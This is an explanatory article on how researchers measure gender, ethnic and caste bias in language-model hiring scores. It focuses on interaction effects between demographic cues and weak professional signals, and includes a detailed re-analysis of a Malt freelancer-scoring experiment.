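# Interaction effects in language-model candidate scoring: when a demographic penalty depends on weak professional signals

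## How language models score candidates and how bias is usually measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing and follow written instructions. Employers and hiring platforms use these models to read job applications and give each candidate a screening score, a number for how well that person suits a particular job. The score helps decide who makes the shortlist. The usual test for gender or ethnic bias compares the average scores of two groups. But a model could score two groups alike when the candidates are strong and differently when it has little information about them, as with a newcomer to the freelance marketplace Malt who has no completed projects. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, and a comparison of averages might miss it.

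### From application to shortlist

In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), one job description asks for a software engineer who has already worked on backend systems and who can use SQL, build REST APIs and write automated tests. The candidate's résumé documents three years of programming in Go and all three skills. The screening software puts both texts into one prompt with an instruction such as "rate suitability from 0 to 100" and sends it to the model. MiniMax-M3, one of the four models in the study, gave this résumé a mean score of 72.0 over 20 calls. The mean fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed the evidence for three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three optional qualifications to the original résumé.

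Many prompts also ask for a reason. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models rate real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The full prompt, in the *Supplemental Material*, gives a teacher's duties and then asks for a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses. It next asks for ratings from 1 to 5 for professionalism, experience and fit, and finally for a rating from 1 to 5 for whether to hire the applicant. The researchers asked for the paragraph first because writing it tends to improve the ratings.

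A score affects a candidate only when an employer acts on it, either by setting a cutoff or by ranking the candidates and reading from the top. Cutoffs do not carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues asked each model for a shortlist-or-reject decision as well as a score, then looked for the cutoff that best reproduced the decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a candidate who scored 60 would pass with the first model but not the second. MiniMax-M3 also shortlisted all three versions of the engineer every time, even though their scores spanned nearly 22 points. Résumé order can also skew rankings, since all four models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second in the prompt.

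It is not always clear what a candidate score measures. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that a platform may be estimating whether a person meets the stated requirements, predicting whether either side will respond, or recommending an interview, and that a single "AI match score" can obscure which of these it measures. According to HR Brew (2026), applicants who sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026 allege that it scores people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and PayPal use the platform, and that the plaintiffs say applicants can neither see nor correct the information about them. These scores may or may not come from a language model, but applicants would have the same complaint either way.

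It is hard to determine how often a person reviews a rejection before it is sent. HR Dive reported a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 35% of the companies using AI in hiring rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage of the process. The figure is a rough estimate, since workers may not know what their employer's software does.

### Changing only the name

An application contains professional signals and demographic cues. Professional signals, such as experience, matching skills, client ratings and degrees, are meant to show ability or fit. Demographic cues suggest gender, ethnicity, age or disability, usually unintentionally. A first name is the classic example, but pronouns, titles and club memberships can also be cues.

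A measured demographic gap can partly reflect other information about the candidate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also described the candidate with words like "decisive" and the female ones with words like "empathetic", which a reader could take as information about how the person works. When the researchers gave both versions identical descriptions, on a subset of 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter and in only one of four playing a senior HR expert, so a good part of the original gap was a response to the adjectives.

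Bias is harder to measure with real applicants because they differ in many ways at once. If women in a pool score higher than men, the model may be favouring women, or the women may be better qualified. In a correspondence experiment, researchers separate these explanations by sending evaluators applications that are identical except for a demographic cue and comparing the responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The method is easy to apply to language models, because a model can score each version of a résumé in a separate session, without access to the others.

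In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of their work, Gaebler and colleagues turned each of 801 real applications into eight, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed mentions of a husband or wife. They also asked the models to state the race and gender of these synthetic applicants, to check that the models recognized the cues. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

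The method detects only a model's response to the cues that the experimenter changes, a limitation the same team openly acknowledges. Even with names and pronouns removed, the researchers could predict race and gender from the remaining text with high accuracy. A model that never saw a name would therefore pass the test but could still penalise a group based on the rest of the text.

### Two ways to put a number on it

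The simplest summary of such an experiment is the average gap, which is the difference in mean score between two groups across all the profiles in the test. If the model only answers yes or no, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so a group's mean score is the share of its candidates who got a yes.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles, each pair alike in everything except that one name was distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, and those pairs cancel out. In 953 pairs only the White-coded candidate got a yes. In 443 only the Black-coded candidate did. The average gap is therefore

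(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

Regulators tend to use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. New York City's audit law requires it, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which an employer's tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The ratio for women is 0.470 / 0.480 = 0.979. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. For tools that produce a score but no decision, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample.

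The same percentage-point gap can produce quite different impact ratios, depending on the overall acceptance rate. In the gender half of the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 25% of candidates, and its acceptance rate was 5.80 percentage points higher for women than for men. That works out at roughly 27.9% against 22.1%, an impact ratio of about 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold. In a model that accepts 91% of candidates, the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.94, well above the threshold.

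When a model gives scores, the measured bias also depends on the cutoff for passing. When Gaebler and colleagues ran the 801 real applications through GPT-3.5, the groups passed at nearly equal rates with a cutoff of 3 out of 5. White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants at a cutoff of 4, but less often at 5. The estimates at the higher cutoffs are imprecise, but an auditor who checked only the cutoff of 3 would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

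### What the averages show

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across models. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings, built four pairs of profiles for each, and told fourteen models to act as an HR manager and answer only "yes" or "no". Because the models gave callback decisions rather than screening scores, the results show only differences large enough to flip an answer. The table shows results for six of the fourteen models.

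| Model and release date | Share of yes answers | Average gap, White minus Black (points) | 95% interval | Pairs with split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 1,396 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 908 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 3,643 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 2,803 |
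| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 1,775 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 1,406 |

The one model from 2023 favoured White-coded names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose statistical significance after correcting for fourteen tests. The gender results show a similar shift. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant with stated norms, but their experiment does not test this.

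They present this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence on newer models looks solid, with thirteen models from eight companies. But the only evidence on older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, and other researchers got a different result from a model of the same name.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five older models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and many of the models gave Black men lower scores. The team's VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a 0 to 100 scale. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. These differences are tiny, but many candidates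 score close to any cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants cleared, the chance of advancing was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, 1.4 higher for White women and 1.4 lower for Black men.

A model's average gap between groups depends on the task. GPT-3.5 favoured women in one experiment and men in another. Gaebler and colleagues also found a gap in favour of women, as An and colleagues had: GPT-3.5 and most of the other models they tested rated female applicants moderately higher. The versions of GPT-3.5 may differ between studies, and the tasks certainly do: a 0–100 score, a 1–5 rating after a written summary, and a one-word callback decision. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied. It favoured women by 1.85 points in callbacks but favoured men in the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected, where the résumés also contained loaded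 adjectives.

The comparison with human recruiters also depends on which estimate is used. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap exceeds the gap in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which they put at 1.6 points within employers. Keita and colleagues cite 2.1 points for the same experiment, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

Recent models look fairly reassuring on averages alone. Most gaps are no more than a point or two, several are indistinguishable from zero, and few favour the groups that human employers have historically favoured. Roy and colleagues tested four recent models and found no significant average difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames.

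The last column of the table is more concerning. GPT-5.4-mini has an average gap of −0.14 points, which is close to zero. Yet in 1,775 of its 24,024 pairs, about one in fourteen, two candidates with the same education and work history got different answers. Of these, 871 went one way and 904 the other, so they nearly cancelled out. The differences could be noise, with a particular name tipping a borderline case, or they could follow a pattern, with White-coded names doing better among some kinds of candidate and Black-coded names among others. Both would produce the same average gap.

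Roy and colleagues found something similar in individual scores. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from the protected group, and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each on the full version of an IT résumé. With two qualifications missing, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. On an incomplete legal résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored the candidate with the protected-group surname 23 points higher. The researchers chose these examples afterwards from 80 named versions of every résumé, and a search that wide will find some large gaps by chance. But in both cases the two candidates scored the same on the complete résumé and differently once something was missing. A near-zero average could mean that a model treats every kind of candidate equally, including those with weak applications, or only that its unequal treatment balances out.

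## What an interaction effect is and what it is not

An interaction effect is the amount by which the effect of one attribute changes with the level of another. In GPT-OSS-120B's scores for Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, the effect of the surname changed by 23 points when two qualifications were missing. Researchers estimate this quantity over many candidates with a short equation.

### Two groups and two levels of a signal

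Take two groups of candidates, A and B, and one professional signal, such as experience, that is either strong or weak. Let *group* equal 1 for candidates from B and 0 for candidates from A. Let *weak* equal 1 when the signal is weak and 0 when it is strong. The mean screening score is then

score = α + θ·group + β·weak + λ·group·weak

The constant α is the mean score of the reference profile, the candidate against whom the equation measures every difference. Here that is a strong candidate from group A. The coefficient θ is the difference that belonging to B makes for a strong candidate, and β is the difference that a weak signal makes for a candidate from A. The product in the last term equals 1 only for weak candidates from B, so λ is whatever happens to them beyond θ and β. With the invented values α = 80, θ = −1, β = −20 and λ = −4, the scores are:

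| | Strong signal | Weak signal | Effect of the weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Group B | 79 | 55 | −24 |
| Gap, B minus A | −1 (θ) | −5 (θ + λ) | −4 (λ) |

The bottom row contains two conditional gaps, which are differences in score between groups among candidates with the same stated professional signals. The gap is θ for strong candidates and θ + λ for weak ones. The −4 in the corner is the difference between these gaps, and also the difference between the groups in the effect of a weak signal. So "the model penalises group B more when experience is weak" and "the model penalises weak experience more in group B" describe the same finding.

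When λ is zero, the two effects add up. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) define interaction as a failure of this additivity and warn that the word implies nothing about an underlying mechanism.

The coefficients also depend on the reference profile. If the reference were a weak candidate from A, the same four scores would give θ = −5 and λ = +4. Readers therefore need to know the reference profile to interpret the sign of λ. θ is the gap at that profile, not the average gap.

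### A larger penalty or a smaller advantage

The same λ can occur in quite different situations. In each row below, λ is −4 and the reference profile is again a strong candidate from group A.

| Case | Gap among strong candidates (θ) | Gap among weak candidates (θ + λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only among weak candidates | 0 | −4 |
| Larger penalty among weak candidates | −1 | −5 |
| Smaller advantage among weak candidates | +6 | +2 |
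| Reversal | +2 | −2 |

A negative λ is a penalty only if θ + λ is also negative. If λ only shrinks group B's advantage, group B still scores higher among weak candidates, and an employer who removed the interaction by setting λ to zero would widen that lead from 2 points to 6.

It is easy to blur this distinction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, showed 29 models pairs of résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and asked which candidate to hire. Some résumés had no work experience section. The team measured effects in log odds, where the odds are the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked. They write that, when experience is absent, models impose "additional penalties on all three marginalised groups". But their estimates for the 20 models with post-training describe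 three different situations:

- Women had an advantage of 0.136 when the résumé listed experience and 0.096 when it did not. Their odds were about 15% better than a man's in one case and 10% better in the other, which is a smaller advantage.
- Disabled candidates went from −0.072 to −0.121, or from odds about 7% worse to 11% worse. This is a larger penalty.
- Black candidates had an advantage of 0.094 with experience. The change when experience was missing, −0.019, was too small to distinguish from zero.

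Only the disabled candidates were at a disadvantage to begin with.

A penalty for a single group can also grow with one weak signal and shrink with another. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score freelancers out of 10 for projects on Malt. An Arabic male name lowered the score by 0.026 points when everything else about the candidate was strong. Among candidates with too little experience, the interaction was +0.071, turning the penalty into an advantage of 0.045. Among those with no reputation on the platform, it was −0.068, deepening the penalty to 0.094. These amounts are all under a tenth of a point, but the claim that the model is harsher on "weak" Arabic-named candidates would be correct only for those with no reputation, not for those with too little experience.

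### Identity with identity, identity with qualification

A second demographic attribute could replace *weak* in the equation. With race and gender, for example, λ would measure how much the score for Black women differs from the score expected from the separate effects of race and gender. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of intersectionality concerns this kind of interaction. A demographic penalty that depends on weak professional signals is instead an interaction between identity and qualification.

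The GPT-3.5 Turbo scores that An and colleagues collected show an interaction between race and gender. White women scored 0.223 points higher than White men, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. If these two effects simply added together, Black women would score 0.080 points below White men. They actually scored 0.379 points above them, so the interaction is 0.459 points, which is larger than either separate effect. Being Black lowered the score among men but raised it among women.

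Newer experiments mostly fail to find such interactions. Wang and colleagues tested race with gender, race with disability, and gender with disability, and could not distinguish any of the three interactions from zero. But when the same models chose between the same résumés, gender and disability each interacted clearly with missing experience, which an auditor who tested only combinations of identities would have missed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar null result for race and gender, but its task was less like candidate scoring, since six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements.

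A test for an interaction between identity and qualification also has to compare demographic groups with each other. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a model labelled Gemini-fast rated an underqualified résumé more than 1.1 standard deviations lower with a name on it than without one, for each of six combinations of race and gender. White men were among the six, so the drop looks more like an effect of including a name than a penalty on any particular group.

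### When the lowest score comes from addition

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, reports what sounds like a textbook interaction. He asked 18 models to rate fictional applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a final job interview and a rented flat. The applicants varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and education, each with two levels. He used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of levels, giving 32 profiles. Each model rated every profile ten times in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

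White men without a degree received the lowest average rating of the eight gender, race and education groups in all three settings, and Black women with a degree received the highest. White men without degrees also ranked last or second to last in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and setting. But the models also favoured women, Black applicants and degree holders separately, and those effects nearly account for the result:

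| Points on a 0–100 scale | Credit | Hiring | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black rather than White | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree rather than no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three effects | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Observed gap, highest minus lowest group | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The match proves less than it seems to. In the invented example above, the average effect of belonging to group B is −3 and the average effect of a weak signal is −22. They sum to −25, exactly the gap between the best group (80) and the worst (55), even though the interaction λ is −4. This always happens with two attributes, because an interaction moves the best and worst groups by the same amount and so doesn't change the gap between them. With three attributes, the same is true of interactions between pairs, and only a three-way interaction can make the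 sum differ from the gap.

A better check starts from the overall mean. If the effects only add up, the lowest group should score below that mean by half the sum of the effects. In hiring, the prediction is 94.68 − 1.82 = 92.86, and White men without degrees averaged 92.71. They averaged 86.62 in housing, against a prediction of 86.73, and 75.87 in credit, slightly above the predicted 75.79. Addition therefore explains nearly all of the group's low position, but this does not rule out interactions. The remaining 0.15 points in hiring could come from a single interaction of about 0.6 points between two attributes, since only a quarter of such an interaction appears in any one group's score. That would be small on a 100-point scale but larger than the average effect of gender.

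Chupilkin argues that broad racial or gender comparisons can miss the position of White men without degrees. That is true of an audit that ignores education, but an audit that reported the three average effects side by side would have recovered almost the whole gap. More than half of the hiring gap is a preference for degrees, which many employers would defend as a professional signal. The experiment tests little else about weak signals, because every job applicant had eight years of relevant experience, all the essential skills and three years of strong performance ratings.

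A low score harms an applicant whether the effects behind it add or interact, but the distinction matters for the remedy. If the effects only add, an employer who eliminates the average gender gap and the average race gap also eliminates the combined gap, but if they interact, both average gaps can be zero while some group still scores lower.

Many audits don't distinguish an interaction from the sum of separate penalties. A common test counts a group as intersectional when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone would predict. Two independent penalties of 3 and 4 points would meet that test, because their total of 7 is worse than either. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built 150 datasets with no interactions and applied a version of this test to 738 subgroups in each. It flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all wrongly. Their own test,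 which compares each subgroup with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. In ratings that 13 language models gave to fictional Indian people on personality and mental health questionnaires, the common test flagged 7.1% of subgroups and their test flagged 3.0%, and the two sets of flagged subgroups were mostly different.

*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tested four published fairness metrics on simulated loan decisions. The metrics gave higher values when race and gender had separate, additive effects than when only their interaction mattered. They measure how far apart the groups are, and additive effects can produce the same distance as an interaction.

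### Points, ratios and pass rates

Whether two effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. Adding the excess risks predicts 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, and multiplying the two relative risks predicts 221.3. The observed risk was somewhat higher than the additive prediction, though not significantly, and far lower than the multiplicative one.

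Pass rates behave in the same way. In this invented example, a model passes fewer candidates from group B at both levels of experience:

| | Strong experience | Weak experience |
|---|---|---|
| Group A pass rate | 80% | 20% |
| Group B pass rate | 72% | 14% |
| Difference | −8 points | −6 points |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of odds | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Group B's disadvantage is smaller among weak candidates when measured in percentage points, but larger when measured as a ratio. The ratio of 0.70 for weak candidates would fail the four-fifths rule, while the ratio of 0.90 for strong candidates would pass. There is practically no interaction in odds, the units that Wang and colleagues used. All three answers are valid. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the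 other in differences, in ratios or in both. A claim of "no interaction" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the scale.

A cutoff can have an even stronger effect. Suppose that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 and that group B scores exactly 2 points lower at every level of experience, so λ is zero in points. Strong candidates average 85 in group A and 83 in group B, and nearly all of them pass a cutoff of 70. Weak candidates average 70 and 68, so 50% and about 34% of them pass. The model applies the same penalty to everyone in group B, but almost all of those who lose an interview because of it are weak candidates.

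Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if a change of scale makes it disappear. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with 1,000 simulated observations, where a significant interaction disappears when the outcome is replaced by its logarithm. A larger penalty or a smaller advantage is removable in principle, but a reversal is not, because rescaling cannot change which group scores higher. A penalty found only among weak candidates is also not removable, provided that the gap among strong ones is truly zero. These two patterns are therefore more convincing evidence that a model treats weak candidates from one group differently.

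For the rest, someone has to choose a scale. Berrington de González and Cox put ease of interpretation first, and note that in public health, differences in probability correspond directly to numbers of people. The same argument favours pass rates in hiring, at least for judging harm, but score points are closer to how the model weighs a candidate.

### The end of the scale

A scale that stops at 100 can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose a model favours group A over group B by 4 points at every level of experience. Without the limit, strong candidates would score 104 in group A and 100 in group B, and weak candidates would score 84 and 80. The limit lowers the 104 to 100, so the strong candidates tie while the weak ones stay 4 points apart, and a uniform penalty looks like one that falls only on weak candidates. The strong candidates do receive equal scores, but λ = −4 would reflect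 the limit of the scale rather than a difference in how the model treats weak experience.

A ceiling may have created an apparent interaction in Chupilkin's hiring experiment, where 14.32% of all ratings were exactly 100, compared with 1.42% in housing and none in credit. A ceiling would push both the highest and the lowest group below their additive predictions. This pattern appears in hiring, where Black women with degrees averaged 96.37 against a predicted 96.50. But a genuine interaction could produce the same pattern, and housing shows a similar one even though very few of its ratings were 100.

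Ceilings can also hide real interactions. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019) simulated two-factor experiments and found that standard tests missed real interactions when scores bunched at either end of the scale. For weak candidates, a floor is the greater concern, because a model that already scores them near zero has little room to penalise one group further.

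Coarse ratings cause a similar problem in the middle of the scale. On a 1 to 5 scale, underlying values of 3.6 and 3.4 round to 4 and 3, while 4.4 and 4.2 both round to 4, so a constant gap of 0.2 becomes a full point for the first pair and zero for the second. When Rahul and colleagues rounded simulated answers to a questionnaire's categories, even their additive test flagged at least one interaction in 20% of the datasets they had built without any, against a target of 5%.

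A hard ceiling cannot explain the result for the two surnames that began this section, because both candidates scored 85 on the complete résumé, which is below the maximum. Scores in the Malt experiment didn't reach the maximum either. The highest was 9 out of 10, though a model that never scores above 9 may have an effective ceiling there.

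## An experiment on a freelance marketplace

Hoffmann and colleagues, who all worked at Malt, tested how a language model weighs each part of a freelancer's profile, and whether the weights change with the freelancer's name. Names made almost no difference on average, but the researchers concluded that "penalties are more severe for minority candidates when combined with weaker signals", such as lower reputation or a partial skill match. Their estimates only partly support this conclusion.

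### One job, sixteen briefs and 10,800 profiles

The experiment covered full-stack developers in France, who build both the visible part of a website and the software behind it. They are the largest group on Malt, and about 90% of them have male first names. Every project brief offered essentially the same six-month job for a banking and insurance client, paying €400 a day, using JavaScript or TypeScript with Node.js, and requiring at least five years of experience. Only four details varied, each between two versions: the recruiter's first name (male or female), the size of the company, whether the work had to be on site, and whether it was full-time or three days a week. Combining these versions gave 16 briefs.

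The freelancer profiles varied much more:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| First name | European male, European female, Arabic male |
| Experience | 1, 5 or 9 years |
| Skills | Node.js (exact match), NestJS (close substitute), Angular (distant) |
| Reputation on Malt | No projects; one project with or without a badge; five projects with or without a badge |
| Daily rate | €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500 |
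| Highest degree | Bachelor's or master's |
| Availability | Full-time or three days a week |
| Preferred location | On site or remote |
| Size of past employer | Small or large |
| Industry of past employer | Banking or e-commerce |

The values came from real Malt profiles, and every completed project had a five-star rating. In one example profile, "Marie" has one completed project and one year of experience, at the insurer AXA. Her headline marks her job title as female, so the gender cue is stronger than a first name alone. The researchers left out Arabic-named women because Malt has few among its full-stack developers.

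Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as a full factorial design with 10,800 profiles, but they do not explain why the levels in the table multiply to 21,600, exactly twice as many. Dropping a level from an attribute with three or five levels could not halve the total, so they probably left one of the two-level attributes out of the full crossing. That would keep every combination of name, experience, skills and reputation. They scored 172,800 pairs, which matches 10,800 profiles each paired with 16 briefs.

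The researchers sent every pair to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model that Malt already used. Their prompt, in French, told the model to act as an expert in matching developers with projects on the platform. They asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2.5 means a 25% chance, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. They included no instruction about fairness because they wanted to see the model's default behaviour.

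The researchers scored each pair three times and averaged the results, which took about 518,000 calls. They also set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in word choice. Only 2.48% of pairs received different scores across the three runs, and the difference was never more than a point. Random variation between calls therefore explains very little of the results.

A hiring probability is a slightly odd measure to ask for because it differs from a rating of fit. A model might lower it because it predicts that recruiters will prefer someone else or, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, that the freelancer will turn the project down. Unlike in the Texas experiment, the model gave the score before the written assessment. Language models write text in order, so the assessment could not have influenced the score.

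### What moved the score

The scores ranged from 3 to 9, with an average of about 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. To see what drove them, the researchers fitted a regression that treats each score as a simple sum:

score = α + Σ β·attribute + error

Here α is the score of the reference profile, a European-named man with a master's degree, the right skills and experience, a rate on target and a strong reputation. His work preferences also match the brief, and he has worked for a large company in the client's industry. Hoffmann and colleagues report that a gap of 0.026 points is 0.31% of this profile's score, so α is about 8.4. Each β is the change in score when one attribute differs from the reference.

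| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects | −1.19 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Close substitute for the required skills | −0.3 |
| Daily rate off target (largest effect) | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
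| Bachelor's rather than master's degree | −0.06 |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Missing experience lowered scores more than anything else, although having nine years instead of five raised them by only 0.07 points. One completed project removed about half of the penalty for having no reputation. Freelancers lost points for charging too little as well as too much. One justification was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Signalling theory in economics describes a similar inference, in which buyers treat price as a clue to quality.

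This sum explains 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, a statistical method that can pick up interactions without the researcher specifying them, explains 93% on the same data, so the model's scoring was close to additive. Adding the largest penalty for each professional attribute gives about −5.4 points, which would take the reference profile from 8.4 to 3.0. This matches the lowest score in the experiment.

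That close fit can't rule out an interaction with names, though. One profile in fifteen has both an Arabic name and no completed projects. If the model subtracted an extra 0.068 points from each of these profiles, the effect would account for less than 0.02% of the variation in scores, so a researcher has to test for it directly.

### When the weights depend on the name

The +0.001 for an Arabic name is an average gap across all the profiles. To estimate conditional gaps, Hoffmann and colleagues ran a second regression, which extends the two-group equation to every attribute at once:

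score = α + θ·group + Σ β·attribute + Σ λ·attribute·group + error

Each attribute now has its own λ. The researchers compared European women with European men, Arabic-named men with European men, and bachelor's-level candidates with master's-level ones.

The results for Arabic-named men are the most detailed. Each row below differs from the reference profile in one respect, and the last column is θ + λ, where θ = −0.026.

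| What is weak or mismatched | Penalty for a European man | Interaction (λ) for an Arabic-named man | Gap, Arabic minus European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.026 |
| No projects, no badge | −1.19 | −0.068 | −0.094 |
| Five projects, no badge | −0.31 | −0.039 | −0.065 |
| Bachelor's degree | about −0.10 | −0.011 | −0.037 |
| One year of experience | −2.25 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 | +0.019 | −0.007 |
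| Prefers remote work, job is on site | −0.50 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Rate €100 below target | −0.48 | +0.033 | +0.007 |

The penalties of 0.31 and 0.48 follow from percentages that Hoffmann and colleagues report alongside the interactions. The model penalised low rates for both groups, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe such rates as "more generously rewarded" when the name is Arabic. The penalty was only slightly smaller for Arabic-named men, at about 0.45 points instead of 0.48.

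Three invented candidates show how the terms combine. In each case, the comparison is with a European-named man whose profile is otherwise the same.

An experienced developer who joins Malt with the right skills but no completed projects would score about 8.4 − 1.19 = 7.2 with a European name. With an Arabic name, he would lose another 0.094 points and score about 7.1.

A junior developer has one year of experience but a strong reputation on the platform. He scores about 8.4 − 2.25 = 6.15 with a European name and 0.045 points more with an Arabic name.

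A beginner with a European name, one year of experience, no completed projects and distant skills scores about 4.3. An Arabic name changes the score by −0.026 − 0.068 + 0.071 + 0.019 = −0.004, which is practically nothing.

The beginner has by far the weakest application but almost the smallest gap. If the model were harsher on Arabic-named candidates whenever their signals were weak, his gap should be the largest of the three. The sum assumes that the separate interactions can be added together, since the regression has no terms for a name combined with two weak signals at once. The profiles contain the combinations needed to test this assumption, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report doing so.

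The experienced newcomer loses 0.094 points because of his name and 1.19, nearly thirteen times as much, because he has no projects. The name gap can still matter near a cutoff. If newcomers' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, it would lower the pass rate by about 3 percentage points at a cutoff in the middle of the curve, and by less at other cutoffs.

### Women and bachelor's-level candidates

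At the reference profile, women and men scored practically the same. Gemini's scoring was more lenient towards women for a bachelor's degree, a high daily rate and too little experience, and stricter for a low daily rate and past work in a different industry. The discussion of these results gives a figure only for the degree, an interaction of +0.014 points in women's favour. A woman with too little experience therefore scored slightly higher than a man with the same profile, which is the opposite of a larger penalty for women among weak candidates.

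A degree is a professional signal rather than a demographic cue, but it provides a yardstick for the name gaps. At the reference profile, candidates with a bachelor's degree scored nearly 0.10 points lower than those with a master's. This minor difference in education had about the same effect as the largest name gap above, for an Arabic-named man with no projects. Among candidates with too little experience, the interaction was +0.066, which shrank the degree gap to about 0.03. The gap also shrank by 0.043 points for candidates who wanted remote work for an on-site job, but grew by 0.016 for those whose skills were a close substitute and by 0.014 for those with distant skills.

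Women, Arabic-named men and bachelor's-level candidates all received a milder penalty for missing experience. This suggests the cause may have more to do with how Gemini scores inexperienced candidates than with Arabic names in particular. Perhaps other details count for less once a score has dropped by more than two points. That could explain why the gap between degrees shrinks, but not why an Arabic name changes from a small disadvantage to a small advantage.

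### The conclusion against the estimates

The claim about weaker signals holds for reputation. Arabic-named men received a larger penalty than European men for having no projects, and also for having five completed projects with perfect ratings but no badge, though the latter is hardly a weak record. The penalty for the missing badge was about 12.5% larger for Arabic-named men than for European men, while the penalty for having no projects was 5.7% larger.

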